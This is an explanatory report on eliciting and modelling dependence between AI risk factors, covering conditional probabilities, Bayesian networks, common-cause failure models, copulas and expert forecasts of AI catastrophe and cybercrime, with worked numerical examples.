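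Asking the same thing in two ways also exposes mistakes. Suppose an expert accepts the marginals and says that M has a 20% chance given C, but that C has a 40% chance given M. The first answer implies that C and M occur together in 6% of periods, and the second implies 4%. The facilitator can show the expert both results and ask which seems right. Clemen and colleagues found that averaging one person's answers from several methods can improve accuracy. Winkler and Clemen (2004) report in *Multiple Methods* that adding experts and adding methods can both help, although each addition helps less than the one before.

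A table of joint probabilities also helps. In a 1983 experiment that Werner and colleagues describe, people who had trouble giving consistent conditional probabilities did much better with such a table. The office therefore gives each expert an on-screen table of the eight combinations of C, M and O, which fills in as the expert answers.

### Words, reviewers and extreme events

Words can work better when the question is about people checking one another. Specialists in human error choose a level of dependence between two tasks and use this formula:

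P(second fails given first fails) = (1 + K × p) / (K + 1)

Here p is the ordinary chance that the second task fails, and K is 19 for low dependence, 6 for medium, 1 for high and 0 for complete. If a second reviewer misses 10% of dangerous outputs, the chance of missing one that the first reviewer missed is 14.5% with low dependence, 23% with medium, 55% with high and 100% with complete. These labels are easy to use, but their numbers are a convention that nobody has checked for AI oversight.

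Experts should be asked about extreme events separately, because two quantities can be weakly related in ordinary years and still reach extreme values together, a tendency called tail dependence. Werner and colleagues describe a 2012 method by Arbenz and Canestraro in which experts first list the causes that could make one quantity extreme. The experts then estimate how likely each cause is, given that the first quantity is extreme, and how likely that cause is to make the second quantity extreme too.

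Suppose an insurer worries that claims for cyberattacks and for business interruption could both be extreme. Its experts think that when cyber claims are extreme, there is a 50% chance that the cause is a fault at a shared cloud provider, a 30% chance that it is a stolen AI model and a 20% chance that it is something else. They put the chance that each cause also makes interruption claims extreme at 60%, 20% and 5% respectively. When cyber claims are extreme, the chance that interruption claims are too is therefore 50% × 60% + 30% × 20% + 20% × 5%, or 37%. The actuaries who tried the method reportedly found it easy. It fits the AI evidence well because experts must name the common cause instead of guessing at a correlation. As with any list of scenarios, they should include an "other" entry.

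### Scoring dependence judgements

An analyst can test experts on dependence with seed questions, as Cooke's method does for single quantities. The analyst needs pairs of quantities whose true relationship is known, and then measures how far each expert's answer is from the truth. A score described by Werner and colleagues does this with the Hellinger distance, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. For two quantities that follow a joint bell curve, with a true correlation r and an expert's estimate s,

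score = 1 − H, where H² = 1 − [(1 − r²)(1 − s²)]^(1/4) / [1 − ((r + s)/2)²]^(1/2)

If the true correlation is 0.6, an expert who says 0.6 scores 1, one who says 0.3 scores 0.85, and one who says 0 scores 0.75. Even an expert who gets the direction wrong and says −0.6 scores 0.55. The score is therefore useful for comparing experts, but it is not a percentage of correct answers.

In a study of how the amount of rain relates to its duration, weighting experts by this score gave a better result than any individual expert. The experts who scored best on dependence were not those who had scored best on single quantities. This agrees with Hanea and Nane's warning, so the office can't reuse the weights from its earlier seed questions. It could write new seed questions from published data, for example by asking how closely models' scores on hacking tests follow their scores on biology tests. That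 question would test how well an expert understands capability, but would be much less useful for testing their judgement of attackers.

### The number of questions

Three factors have three pairs, which is manageable, but the number of pairs among n factors is n(n − 1)/2. Jackson and colleagues point out that a risk model with five parameters has ten pairs and one with ten has 45. Fully describing n yes-or-no factors takes 2ⁿ − 1 separate probabilities, which is seven for three factors, 31 for five and 1,023 for ten.

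Jackson and colleagues say that most current AI risk models assume that their parameters are independent, and that this assumption is "rarely justified". AI capabilities tend to improve together. An AI model that is useful for writing malicious software is probably also useful for hiding it from defenders, so a risk model that treats those two steps as independent will understate the chance that both succeed.

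In the workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues warn that estimating every dependence can defeat the purpose, because each one adds a number that experts may know very little about. They see this added uncertainty as a good reason to keep models small. That seems right for a test like the office's, where a few broad factors with honest estimates of dependence are more useful than 20 narrow ones multiplied together.

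Clemen and Reilly (1999) offer a compromise for larger models. The analyst collects the distribution of each quantity and the correlation between each pair, then joins the distributions into one with a mathematical function called a copula. This requires far fewer answers from experts than a complete set of conditional probabilities, but it depends on them judging correlations reliably.

A different shortcut applies when several causes can each produce the same effect on their own. Experts estimate the chance that each cause would produce the effect if all the others were absent. The analyst then calculates the chance that at least one of them produces it. If stolen model weights would cause an oversight failure with a 40% probability, a sudden cut in safety staff with 20%, and unlisted causes with 10%, the probability of failure with all of them present is 1 − 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 57%. For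 ten listed causes, experts give 11 estimates (one for each cause and one for unlisted causes) instead of 1,024 conditional probabilities.

In an experiment with an invented phenomenon, anti-gravity in an unknown rock, people learned about three causes from a simulation and then estimated their effects. Asking for the effect of each cause gave the most accurate answers, and asking directly for conditional probabilities gave the least accurate. But estimates of separate effects can't describe causes that matter only in combination. The largest loss in the office's example comes from C, M and O together, so this method could help experts estimate O but couldn't replace the joint test.

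### Conditioning on a shared driver

Much of the dependence between AI risks may come from one shared driver, such as the speed of AI progress. Experts can then estimate each risk once for slow progress and once for rapid progress. If the risks are independent within each case, ten risks require 21 probabilities, two for each risk and one for the driver. Using marginal probabilities and pairwise correlations would require 55 numbers. With only three factors, the driver method requires seven numbers, the same as a complete description of their joint probabilities. The office therefore asks about its factors directly.

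To decide whether to include a driver, analysts can ask how much an expert's range would narrow if the expert knew it. Werner and colleagues give the example of a building project whose completion time depends on rain. If an expert's range is ten days wide without knowing the weather and would be five days wide on average knowing it, the weather accounts for half of the range. An AI expert could similarly estimate how soon a downloadable model will match today's best hacking systems, giving one range without knowing the pace of progress and another knowing it.

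The method fails if the driver does not account for an important link. Two developers that use the same testing company can fail together whether progress is slow or rapid. If progress is rapid, an early incident might frighten governments into strengthening oversight, which would make later failures less likely. An analyst who assumes independence within each case will miss both effects.

### Forecasts under slow and rapid progress

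The largest published set of AI risk forecasts under named scenarios comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make forecasts every month. The ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, also included superforecasters and members of the public.

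The figures below are expert medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). In the slow-progress scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. A catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
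|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

The institute summarises the difference in catastrophe risk as roughly fivefold, which is correct for 2050 and 2100, but the 2030 figure rises by a factor of 12.5. Optimistic and pessimistic forecasters agreed that the main reason is that faster progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. This supports a link between capability and oversight failure. Some forecasters also expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before one could kill 10% of humanity, which would weaken the link.

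The cybercrime forecasts start from losses of nearly $21 billion in 2025. Under rapid progress, experts saw a one-in-four chance that losses would reach $93 billion or more by 2031. Many expected fraud using faked voices or video and personalised messages to drive the increase. The 2026 forecasts help explain how to interpret conditional questions. Experts expected higher losses in 2026 under rapid progress, even though the scenarios describe AI in 2030, which can't cause losses four years earlier. This is presumably because a world that reaches the rapid scenario by 2030 would already be moving faster in 2026. For the same reason, the fivefold increase in catastrophe risk isn't an estimate of how much slowing AI down would help.

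On democracy, the panel estimated how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040. The Economist Intelligence Unit rates two of them, China and Russia, as authoritarian. Without a stated scenario, the median expert expected roughly the same number in 2040. Under rapid progress, the median expert gave about a 25% chance that at least four would be authoritarian by then, and a 5% chance of at least five. Forecasters with higher estimates argued that AI would improve tools for surveillance, censorship and repression.

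The panel also estimated the chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause by 2100. Under rapid progress, the median was 15%, compared with 10% for AI alone. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI under rapid progress and roughly 30% under slow progress. Some forecasters argued that AI was becoming involved in nearly every route to catastrophe, while others thought the dangers apart from AI were substantial.

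The median probability given to a smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that such a disaster, if it happens, comes by 2035 and a 25% chance that it comes by 2031. They most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. They less often expected it to come from deliberate use of AI as a weapon or from transport accidents. This ranking is a reason for the office to keep its scenario in which a capable system causes harm without anyone trying to misuse it.

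Experts and superforecasters also gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Experts put the chance at 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count because the company had already released them.

### How likely the scenarios are

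To combine the two columns of forecasts, an analyst needs the probability of each scenario, which the institute's Wave 9 report doesn't give. The closest figures come from an earlier LEAP question about the end of 2030. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the average expert thought that 23% of panelists would say the world most closely matched the rapid scenario and 28% would choose the slow one, which leaves 49% for the moderate scenario.

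These figures are expected vote shares, not probabilities. An expert could be certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and 49% "moderate", and so give "rapid" no chance of winning the vote. The figures may also be out of date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts who answered the same question in 2025 and 2026 slightly raised their forecasts of AI's impact by 2040.

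If an analyst treated the shares as probabilities anyway, the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050 would be between 1.9% and 3.9%. The lower figure comes from assigning the moderate scenario the same 1% risk as the slow one, and the higher figure from assigning it the same 5% risk as the rapid one. The range is a rough illustration of scale, not a forecast by the panel.

Uncertainty about the scenario also makes separate harms dependent. Suppose that progress will be either slow or rapid, with equal probability, and that catastrophe and democratic backsliding are independent within each scenario. The panel put the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 at 1% under slow progress and 5% under rapid progress. It put the chance of democratic backsliding at 25% under rapid progress, and for slow progress this example uses an invented 5%.

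The overall chance of a catastrophe is then 3% and the chance of backsliding is 15%. Multiplying them as if they were independent gives 0.45%. The correct joint probability is half of 5% × 25% plus half of 1% × 5%, which is 0.65%, or 44% higher. Someone who saw the backsliding happen would raise their estimate of the chance of being in the rapid world from 50% to 83%, and of a catastrophe from 3% to 4.3%. The correlation between the two harms is only about 0.03, which would look negligible in a list of correlations.

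### Why medians cannot be combined

That calculation combines the panel's medians as if one person held them all, but the expert with the median answer to one question may be far from the median on another. The invented example below shows how much this can affect the result.

| Expert | Chance of rapid progress | Chance of catastrophe if progress is rapid | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
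| 2 | 20% | 40% | 8% |
| 3 | 60% | 5% | 3% |
| Median | 20% | 5% | 3% |

Multiplying the first two medians, 20% and 5%, gives 1%, but the median of the experts' own joint estimates is 3%, and the average is 3.7%. No one on the panel believes both the 20% and the 5%. The same problem affects the Wave 9 figures for a smaller disaster. Multiplying the experts' 62% by the 50% chance that it would come by 2035 gives 31%, but the median answer might have been different if the institute had asked about 2035 directly.

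An analyst can avoid this by calculating each person's joint probability before combining the results. The institute did this for AI's share of catastrophic risk, calculating the share for each respondent and then taking the median.

The office follows the same order but uses averages. Suppose one expert gives C a 10% chance and M a 50% chance given C, while another gives C a 50% chance and M a 10% chance given C. Both therefore give C and M together a 5% chance. Averaging their conditional probabilities gives 30%, but dividing the average joint probability by the average for C gives 5%/30%, or about 17%. Only the second figure is consistent with the averaged probabilities. Medians would cause another problem, because the medians for the eight combinations may not add up to 100%.

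Averaging experts' probabilities can create dependence that no expert believes in. Suppose one expert gives both C and O a 10% chance, another gives both a 50% chance, and each considers them independent. Their joint probabilities are 1% and 25%, which average to 13%, but the averaged marginals of 30% would give only 9% under independence. The added dependence is reasonable for an office that doesn't know which expert is right, because if C occurred, it would be evidence for the second expert's higher probabilities. It would be a mistake if the experts knew for a physical or legal reason that the two factors were independent.

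### The limits set by the marginals

Before accepting any dependence estimates, the office checks that they are possible. The marginal probabilities limit how often factors can coincide, and these limits are known as the Fréchet bounds. For three factors,

P(C) + P(M) + P(O) − 2 ≤ P(C, M and O) ≤ the smallest of P(C), P(M) and P(O)

and the joint probability can't be below zero. The lower limit matters only for common events. Three factors with an 80% chance each must coincide at least 40% of the time, because the periods in which at least one is missing can't cover more than 60%. The office's marginals are 30%, 10% and 20%, which add up to far less than 200%, so the joint probability of all three can be anything from 0% to 10%.

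The joint probability of two factors again can't exceed the smaller marginal. C and M can coincide in at most 10% of periods, so the probability of M given C can't exceed 10%/30%, or 33%. If an expert describes their dependence as "high" and the analyst uses the human-error formula to convert that to a 55% probability of M given C, the result contradicts the marginals. The expert, not the facilitator, should decide whether to lower the conditional probability or revise the marginals.

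### The conditionals in the example

After discussion and a second private estimate, the office's experts produce four invented averages. M has a 20% chance if C occurs. O has a 50% chance if C and M both occur, 30% if C occurs without M, and 20% if M occurs without C. Together with the marginals, these averages determine the probability of every combination of C, M and O.

A dangerous capability (C) is present in 30% of periods, and a misuse attempt (M) occurs in 20% of those, so both occur in 6% of all periods. M occurs in 10% of periods overall, which leaves 4% in which it occurs without C. Since C is absent in 70% of periods, the chance of M in a period without C is 4%/70%, or 5.7%. A misuse attempt is therefore 3.5 times as likely in a period with a dangerous capability as in one without.

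The remaining number is the chance of O when neither C nor M is present. The other three cases account for this much of O:

- C and M: 6% × 50% = 3%
- C without M: 24% × 30% = 7.2%
- M without C: 4% × 20% = 0.8%

These add up to 11%. The marginal probability of O is 20%, so the other 9% must come from the 66% of periods with neither factor, and the conditional probability of O in those periods is 9%/66%, or 13.6%. The experts never estimated this number directly, so the office asks them whether it seems plausible.

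The first line also gives a 3% joint probability for all three factors, which is within the 10% limit. The conditional probabilities imply that C and O coincide in 10.2% of periods and M and O in 3.8%. All three factors can't coincide more often than any two of them do, so the estimates for the pairs alone would have lowered the upper limit from 10% to 3.8%.

The experts' estimates could have failed this check. If they had put the probability of O at 90% when C and M were both present and at 70% when C was present without M, those two cases would have produced an oversight failure in 22.2% of periods, more than the 20% they had given for all periods. A panel worried about capable AI might have found each answer reasonable, but it would have had to change one of the estimates.

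## Building the joint probability model

The office can now calculate the probability of every combination of a dangerous capability (C), a misuse attempt (M) and an oversight failure (O). With many more factors, experts can't supply enough numbers for a complete table, so analysts use models that need fewer inputs but rely on stronger assumptions.

### A complete table

The chain rule gives the joint probability in each row of the table. For a factor that is absent, the analyst uses 100% minus its probability. All the figures are invented.

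| Factors present | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| C, M and O | 30% × 20% × 50% | 3.0% |
| C and M | 30% × 20% × 50% | 3.0% |
| C and O | 30% × 80% × 30% | 7.2% |
| C only | 30% × 80% × 70% | 16.8% |
| M and O | 70% × 5.7% × 20% | 0.8% |
| M only | 70% × 5.7% × 80% | 3.2% |
| O only | 70% × 94.3% × 13.6% | 9.0% |
| None | 70% × 94.3% × 86.4% | 57.0% |

The office can also use the table to reason backwards from a failure. Suppose it learns that oversight failed at some point but knows nothing else. The four rows with O add up to 20%, and the two that also include C add up to 10.2%. The probability that a dangerous capability was present therefore rises from 30% to 51%. By the same method, the probability of a misuse attempt rises from 10% to 19%.

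The most common mistake is to use a marginal probability where a conditional one belongs. If the analyst used the overall 20% for O in the first row instead of 50%, the calculated probability of all three factors would be 1.2% instead of 3%. A less obvious weakness is that errors in other estimates carry over into the "O only" row, because the office calculated it as the remainder of O's 20%. If the experts should have said 22% for O, and their conditional probabilities were right, the whole difference would raise that row from 9% to 11%.

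### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram with a node for each variable and arrows between them. An arrow from C to O makes C a parent of O and means that the probability of an oversight failure depends directly on whether a dangerous capability is present. Each node has a table of probabilities, with one row for every combination of its parents' states.

In the office's network, arrows run from C to M, from C to O and from M to O. C needs one probability, M needs two and O needs four, so the network takes seven numbers, the same as the complete table. The network saves work only if the analyst can leave out an arrow. With ten yes-or-no factors and no more than two parents each, a network needs at most 35 probabilities, compared with 1,023 for a complete table.

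The typical mistake is to leave out an arrow that belongs in the model. If the analyst removes the arrow from M to O, assuming that oversight depends only on how capable the systems are, O has a 34% chance with C and a 14% chance without it. The probability of all three factors occurring together falls from 3% to 2%, but all three marginal probabilities stay the same, as does the probability of C and O together. Checking the marginals would therefore not reveal the mistake.

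Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose using Bayesian networks to improve the thresholds at which AI developers promise extra safeguards. They found that most published thresholds for cyber risk are all-or-nothing and rely on undefined words such as "meaningful". A few contain numbers. The AI company Magic, for example, uses a tenfold fall in what it costs an expert attacker to find new security flaws or break critical infrastructure. A network would instead give the probability that AI had crossed a threshold, and analysts could update that probability after each new test or incident.

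Their worked example is phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. The network links variables such as the AI's command of language and the quality of email filters to whether an employee opens a malicious message. Jackson and colleagues present the network as an illustration, but they cite an experiment that could supply some of its numbers. In that study, 54% of people clicked on links in messages that an AI system had researched and written, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing.

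To see how such a network works, suppose that AI writes half of all phishing messages, and that filters let through 20% of those and 10% of the rest. These three figures are invented. With click rates of 54% for AI messages and 12% for the others, the chance that a message is written by AI, gets through and is clicked is 50% × 20% × 54%, or 5.4%. The chance for other messages is 50% × 10% × 12%, or 0.6%. The total chance of a click is 6%, so AI wrote 90% of the messages that were clicked, even though it wrote only half of those sent.

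Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a small set of past cases. For example, if an expert gives a safeguard a 20% chance of failing, and that estimate has a weight of ten cases, it counts as two failures in ten. If testers then observe four failures in 40 attempts, the combined estimate is six in 50, or 12%. Someone has to choose the weight, and that choice strongly affects the result when there are few tests.

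They acknowledge that networks often reduce each step to success or failure, which leaves out partial successes, and that analysts have to keep reviewing the arrows as well as the probabilities. They also note that data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce, and that security companies may overstate threats in their reports to sell their products.

Each extra yes-or-no parent doubles the number of rows in a node's probability table, and variables with more states make the table even larger. In the phishing example, the increase in attacks due to AI has four possible states. If that node had three parents with four states each, experts would need to fill in 64 rows with three numbers each, or 192 probabilities.

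The arrows also can't form a loop, although real causes often do. An oversight failure may lead a developer to improve its monitoring, which makes the next failure less likely. Touzet and colleagues point out that attackers also learn, using what went wrong in their first 100 attempts to design the next one, so a model that treats attempts as independent underestimates the chance that one eventually succeeds. An analyst can remove the loop by giving every factor a separate node for each year, with arrows that run only forwards in time. For the office's three factors, this would mean 15 nodes and many more questions for the experts.

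### Multiplying the steps of an attack

SaferAI's cyberattack models are the most detailed published application of these networks to AI misuse. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies SaferAI's six-step method to nine scenarios: phishing by amateurs, theft of company data, theft and resale of passwords, attacks that overload websites, ransomware against small companies, ransomware against large ones, sabotage of small infrastructure sites, sabotage of large ones, and espionage by the most capable states.

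To estimate the probability that an attack succeeds, Murray and colleagues divide an attack into up to 14 steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics. The attack succeeds only if every necessary step does, so they multiply the steps' probabilities:

P(attack succeeds) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 given step 1) × P(step 3 given steps 1 and 2) × …

This is the chain rule again, and it holds even if the steps are strongly dependent. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at any step 90% of the time, while the rest succeed 10% of the time. The average attacker has a 50% chance at each step, and multiplying those averages over three steps gives 12.5%. But most attackers who pass the first step are skilled, so the chance of passing the second is 82%, and the chance of passing the third after both is 89%. The correct probability of passing all three is 50% × 82% × 89%,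 or 36.5%.

Murray and colleagues simplify the questions by asking experts to condition each step only on the one before it. This is exact if nobody can pass a step without passing all the earlier ones, but otherwise it loses some information. If an expert in the example also answered 82% for the third step, because they were thinking only of attackers who had passed the second, the result would be 33.6%. That error is small compared with the error from assuming independence.

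For some steps, attackers can try several techniques and need only one to work. Murray and colleagues combine two such techniques with the formula P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B), which assumes independence. If each technique has a 30% chance of working, the formula gives a 51% chance that at least one does. But if the same defence blocks both, they may succeed or fail together, and the true chance could be as low as 30%. When dependence is positive, assuming independence overstates risk if one success is enough and understates it if every step has to succeed.

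Estimates for different steps can share the same uncertainty even when experts answer conditional questions. Suppose an expert thinks companies' defences are equally likely to be weak or strong. Each of ten steps succeeds 80% of the time against weak defences and 40% of the time against strong ones. An analyst who draws a value for each step separately gets an average chance of 0.6% that all ten succeed. But if defences are weak at one step, they are weak at all ten, so the correct average is 5.4%, about nine times as high. Murray and colleagues draw each simulated case from a single expert, which keeps that expert's estimates together. This accounts for disagreement between experts, but an uncertainty that affects all of one expert's answers needs its own variable, such as the strength of defences.

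Murray and colleagues found that the best AI systems of late 2025 raised the estimated yearly loss in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest proportional increase in phishing. The benchmarks for those systems were Cybench, where the best model solved 55% of tasks, and BountyBench, a set of real software flaws, where the best solved 12.5%. When they assumed a system that could solve every task, estimated losses rose much further. The increase came mainly from more attackers in some scenarios, and from a higher success rate or greater damage in others.

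The two exceptions were espionage and ransomware against large companies, where estimated losses fell. Some of the decrease may be real, since a mediocre AI tool can slow down an expert hacker. The rest probably comes from the method. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those used for attacks without AI, and shortening a long upper tail lowers the average even if the typical case stays the same.

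Human experts estimated only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. Murray and colleagues invited 43 experts, and nine took part. Language models simulating experts supplied the estimates for the other eight scenarios. In the ransomware scenario, which both groups estimated, the language models' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts predicted a much larger rise in total losses, more than ten times as large in some comparisons. The seven-out-of-nine result is therefore more useful as a demonstration than as a finding, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

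The models also cover less than the office's test. They assume that attackers have full use of the AI system, and they leave out new defences. In the office's terms, they estimate the harm once a capability is present and its safeguards have failed to keep attackers out. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying this estimate by the probability that attackers get full use of the system, which would have to be conditional on the attackers' skill.

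### Common-cause models

An oversight failure usually requires several safeguards to fail together. The beta-factor model, which nuclear engineers have used for decades, estimates how often that happens. It splits each component's failures into those that affect it alone and those that affect the whole group. The share of failures that are common is called beta (β). If two identical safeguards each fail with a small probability p,

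P(both fail) ≈ β × p + [(1 − β) × p]²

Suppose two safeguards each fail 1% of the time, and a tenth of each one's failures come from a shared cause that disables both. Shared causes then make both fail in 0.1% of cases, and separate failures coincide in another 0.9% × 0.9%, or 0.0081%, for a total of about 0.108%. Assuming independence would give 0.01%, less than a tenth of that.

Adding a third safeguard of the same kind reduces the probability of total failure only from 0.108% to 0.100%, because no number of extra safeguards can prevent the shared failures. If the safeguards failed independently, the third would make total failure 100 times rarer. A developer with limited money would therefore do better to look for the shared cause.

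*Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) gives typical values of beta as 1% to 10% for well-designed backup equipment, and higher if components share their surroundings, design or maintenance. Its stressed case uses 50%. Some engineers calculate beta from a checklist. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2022) describes a method in which the assessor grades eight aspects of a nuclear control system from A to E, adds up the points for each grade and divides by 51,000. The worst grade on every aspect gives a beta of 30%, and the best gives 0.1%.

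Nobody has a tested checklist for AI safeguards. Two monitors built on the same language model share their design and training, so a beta of 1% to 10% would be hard to defend. At a beta of 50%, two monitors that each miss 1% of dangerous actions would both miss about 0.5%. Using different models would reduce this overlap but probably not eliminate it. *Modelling common cause failures of large digital I&C systems with coloured Petri nets* (2014) makes the same point about nuclear control systems, where diversity reduces common failures but never removes them.

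The beta-factor model's main fault is that it assumes a common cause disables every component, which is a problem when there are three or more. The alpha-factor model instead estimates the share of failures that involve exactly one component, exactly two, and so on, as *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) explains. Suppose that among 100 failures in a group of three monitors, 90 affect one monitor, eight affect two and two affect all three. On average, each monitor takes part in about 37 failures and shares 4.7 of them, or 12.5%, with any particular other monitor. A beta-factor model with a beta of 12.5% would give the right number of shared failures for each pair, but it would predict 4.7 failures of all three monitors instead of two.

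The alpha-factor model needs records of how many components failed in each event, and even nuclear engineers have few of those. Some models distinguish a common cause that disables every component from one that disables only some. The second kind better describes a new jailbreak that defeats most, but not all, of a developer's filters.

An analyst has to identify the common causes before these formulas can help. *The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform* (2015) describes software that lets an engineer specify a common cause, such as debris from a burst aircraft engine, and calculate its effect on the whole system. The program treats all other faults as independent, so if an engineer overlooks a common cause, the result will assume that the faults it produces are independent.

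Failures can also happen in sequence instead of all at once. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) describes a 2008 accident at the Large Hadron Collider in which an electrical fault produced an arc, which damaged equipment and released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel. The helium escaped much faster than an earlier risk analysis had considered credible. An event tree suits a sequence like this better than a beta factor, which describes how often failures coincide.

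### The one-factor threshold model

Some common causes are conditions that vary by degree, such as the speed of AI progress. The one-factor threshold model gives each factor a hidden score and assumes that the factor occurs if its score is high enough. The score combines a shared driver, Z, with an influence that affects only that factor:

score = √ρ × Z + √(1 − ρ) × own influence

Z and the separate influences are independent, and each follows a standard bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The number ρ (rho) lies between 0 and 1 and is the correlation between any two scores. The analyst sets each threshold so that the factor has the right marginal probability, p. If the driver has the value z, the factor's probability is

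P(factor given z) = Φ[(Φ⁻¹(p) + √ρ × z) / √(1 − ρ)]

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve quantity is below x, and Φ⁻¹ reverses that calculation. For O, p is 20% and Φ⁻¹(p) is −0.84. If ρ is 0.4 and the driver is two standard deviations above average, the formula gives Φ(0.55), or 71%. The table below applies the formula to all three factors. The factors are independent for a given value of the driver, so the last column is the product of the other three.

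| Shared driver | C | M | O | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average (z = 0) | 25% | 5% | 14% | 0.2% |
| One standard deviation higher (z = 1) | 56% | 20% | 39% | 4.4% |
| Two standard deviations higher (z = 2) | 83% | 49% | 71% | 29% |

Averaging the last column over every possible value of Z gives 3.0%, the same as in the experts' table. The pairwise probabilities are also close to the table's. In the model, C and M coincide in 5.8% of periods (6% in the table), C and O in 10.3% (10.2%), and M and O in 4.4% (3.8%). The model has only four inputs, the three marginals and ρ, but the office had to choose ρ to match a joint probability it already knew. An office without the complete table would have to ask experts about at least one pair.

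Analysts can easily enter the wrong correlation for ρ, which is the correlation between the hidden scores. Here ρ is 0.4, while the correlations between the yes-or-no factors in the office's table range from 0.15 to 0.23. An analyst who entered 0.2 would get a 1.6% probability of all three factors together, about half the correct figure. The model also assumes that the driver pushes every factor in the same direction with the same strength, so it can't describe rapid progress that encourages attackers but also frightens governments into improving oversight.

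### Copulas and tail dependence

Instead of yes-or-no factors, the office could model the hours before anyone stops harmful use, the number of attempts and the amount of damage. To join the separate distributions of such quantities into one, an analyst can use a copula. Sklar's theorem says that any joint distribution can be written this way. For two quantities X and Y,

P(X ≤ x and Y ≤ y) = copula[P(X ≤ x), P(Y ≤ y)]

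The copula works with percentiles, so the analyst can first choose a distribution for each quantity and then choose how their percentiles are related. If the quantities are independent, the copula multiplies its two input probabilities.

A Gaussian copula takes its pattern from two correlated bell-curve quantities. A t copula divides both quantities by the same random number, so when that number is small, both results are likely to be extreme. Lower values of another setting, the degrees of freedom, make these joint extremes more common.

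The difference matters most in the tail. The table shows the probability that one quantity is in its worst share of cases, given that the other is in its own worst share. Both copulas have a correlation of 0.5, and the t copula has four degrees of freedom.

| Worst share of cases | Independent | Gaussian copula | t copula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 24% | 34% |
| 1% | 1% | 13% | 29% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% | 26% |
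| The limit, as the share shrinks to zero | 0% | 0% | 25% |

The last row gives the standard measure of tail dependence, which is zero for any Gaussian copula with a correlation below 1. To see why, suppose two bell-curve quantities have a correlation of 0.5 and one has an extreme value x. The other then has an expected value of x/2 and a spread of 0.87 around it. To reach x as well, it has to exceed its expected value by x/2. That gap grows with x while the spread stays the same, so joint extremes become relatively rarer. In a t copula, an extreme value is a sign that the shared divisor was small, which widens the other quantity's spread too.

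For a t copula with ν degrees of freedom and correlation ρ, the limit is

tail dependence = 2 × T[−√((ν + 1) × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ))]

where T(x) is the probability that a quantity with a t distribution and ν + 1 degrees of freedom is below x. With four degrees of freedom, this is 25% for a correlation of 0.5 and still about 8% for a correlation of zero.

The typical mistake is to choose a Gaussian copula because it is familiar. Analysts can seldom detect this mistake from ordinary data, since 100 records contain only about one case in the worst 1%. They can instead ask experts directly about extremes, as the insurer in the earlier example did. If that insurer's 37% referred to the worst 1% of cases, it would be higher than either copula in the table gives, and the analyst would need a stronger correlation or fewer degrees of freedom.

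Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, applies a Gaussian copula to a hypothetical delivery business that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them. Because AI data are scarce, Perrier starts from distributions for similar work without AI, then assumes better typical performance and adds a small chance of a much worse failure, about 2% for forecasting. The total combines the results of the three stages.

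| | Average | Value at risk (95%) | Expected shortfall (worst 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 13.0 | 42.8 | 50.5 |
| AI in the warehouse only | 10.9 | 37.8 | 44.8 |
| AI at every stage | 11.8 | 30.6 | 63.1 |

With AI at every stage, the average and the value at risk are both lower than without AI, but the expected shortfall is 25% higher. Full automation would look safer on the first two measures alone. The example isn't evidence about AI, because Perrier assumed the rare failures that produce the result. One of those assumptions also seems wrong, because the rare forecasting errors average 3.7 while routine errors have a standard deviation of 10. Most of the supposedly extreme errors would therefore fall within the usual range of routine errors.

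Perrier also modelled the business with a Markov chain, in which each stage moves between normal operation, minor failure and major failure with set probabilities. In that version, AI at every stage was worse on all three measures, and the expected shortfall rose from 130 to 211. The contrast between the two versions shows that an assessor should try more than one model before drawing a conclusion about the tail, but not which method is better, because the versions use different assumptions about failures as well as different mathematics.

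### Monte Carlo simulation

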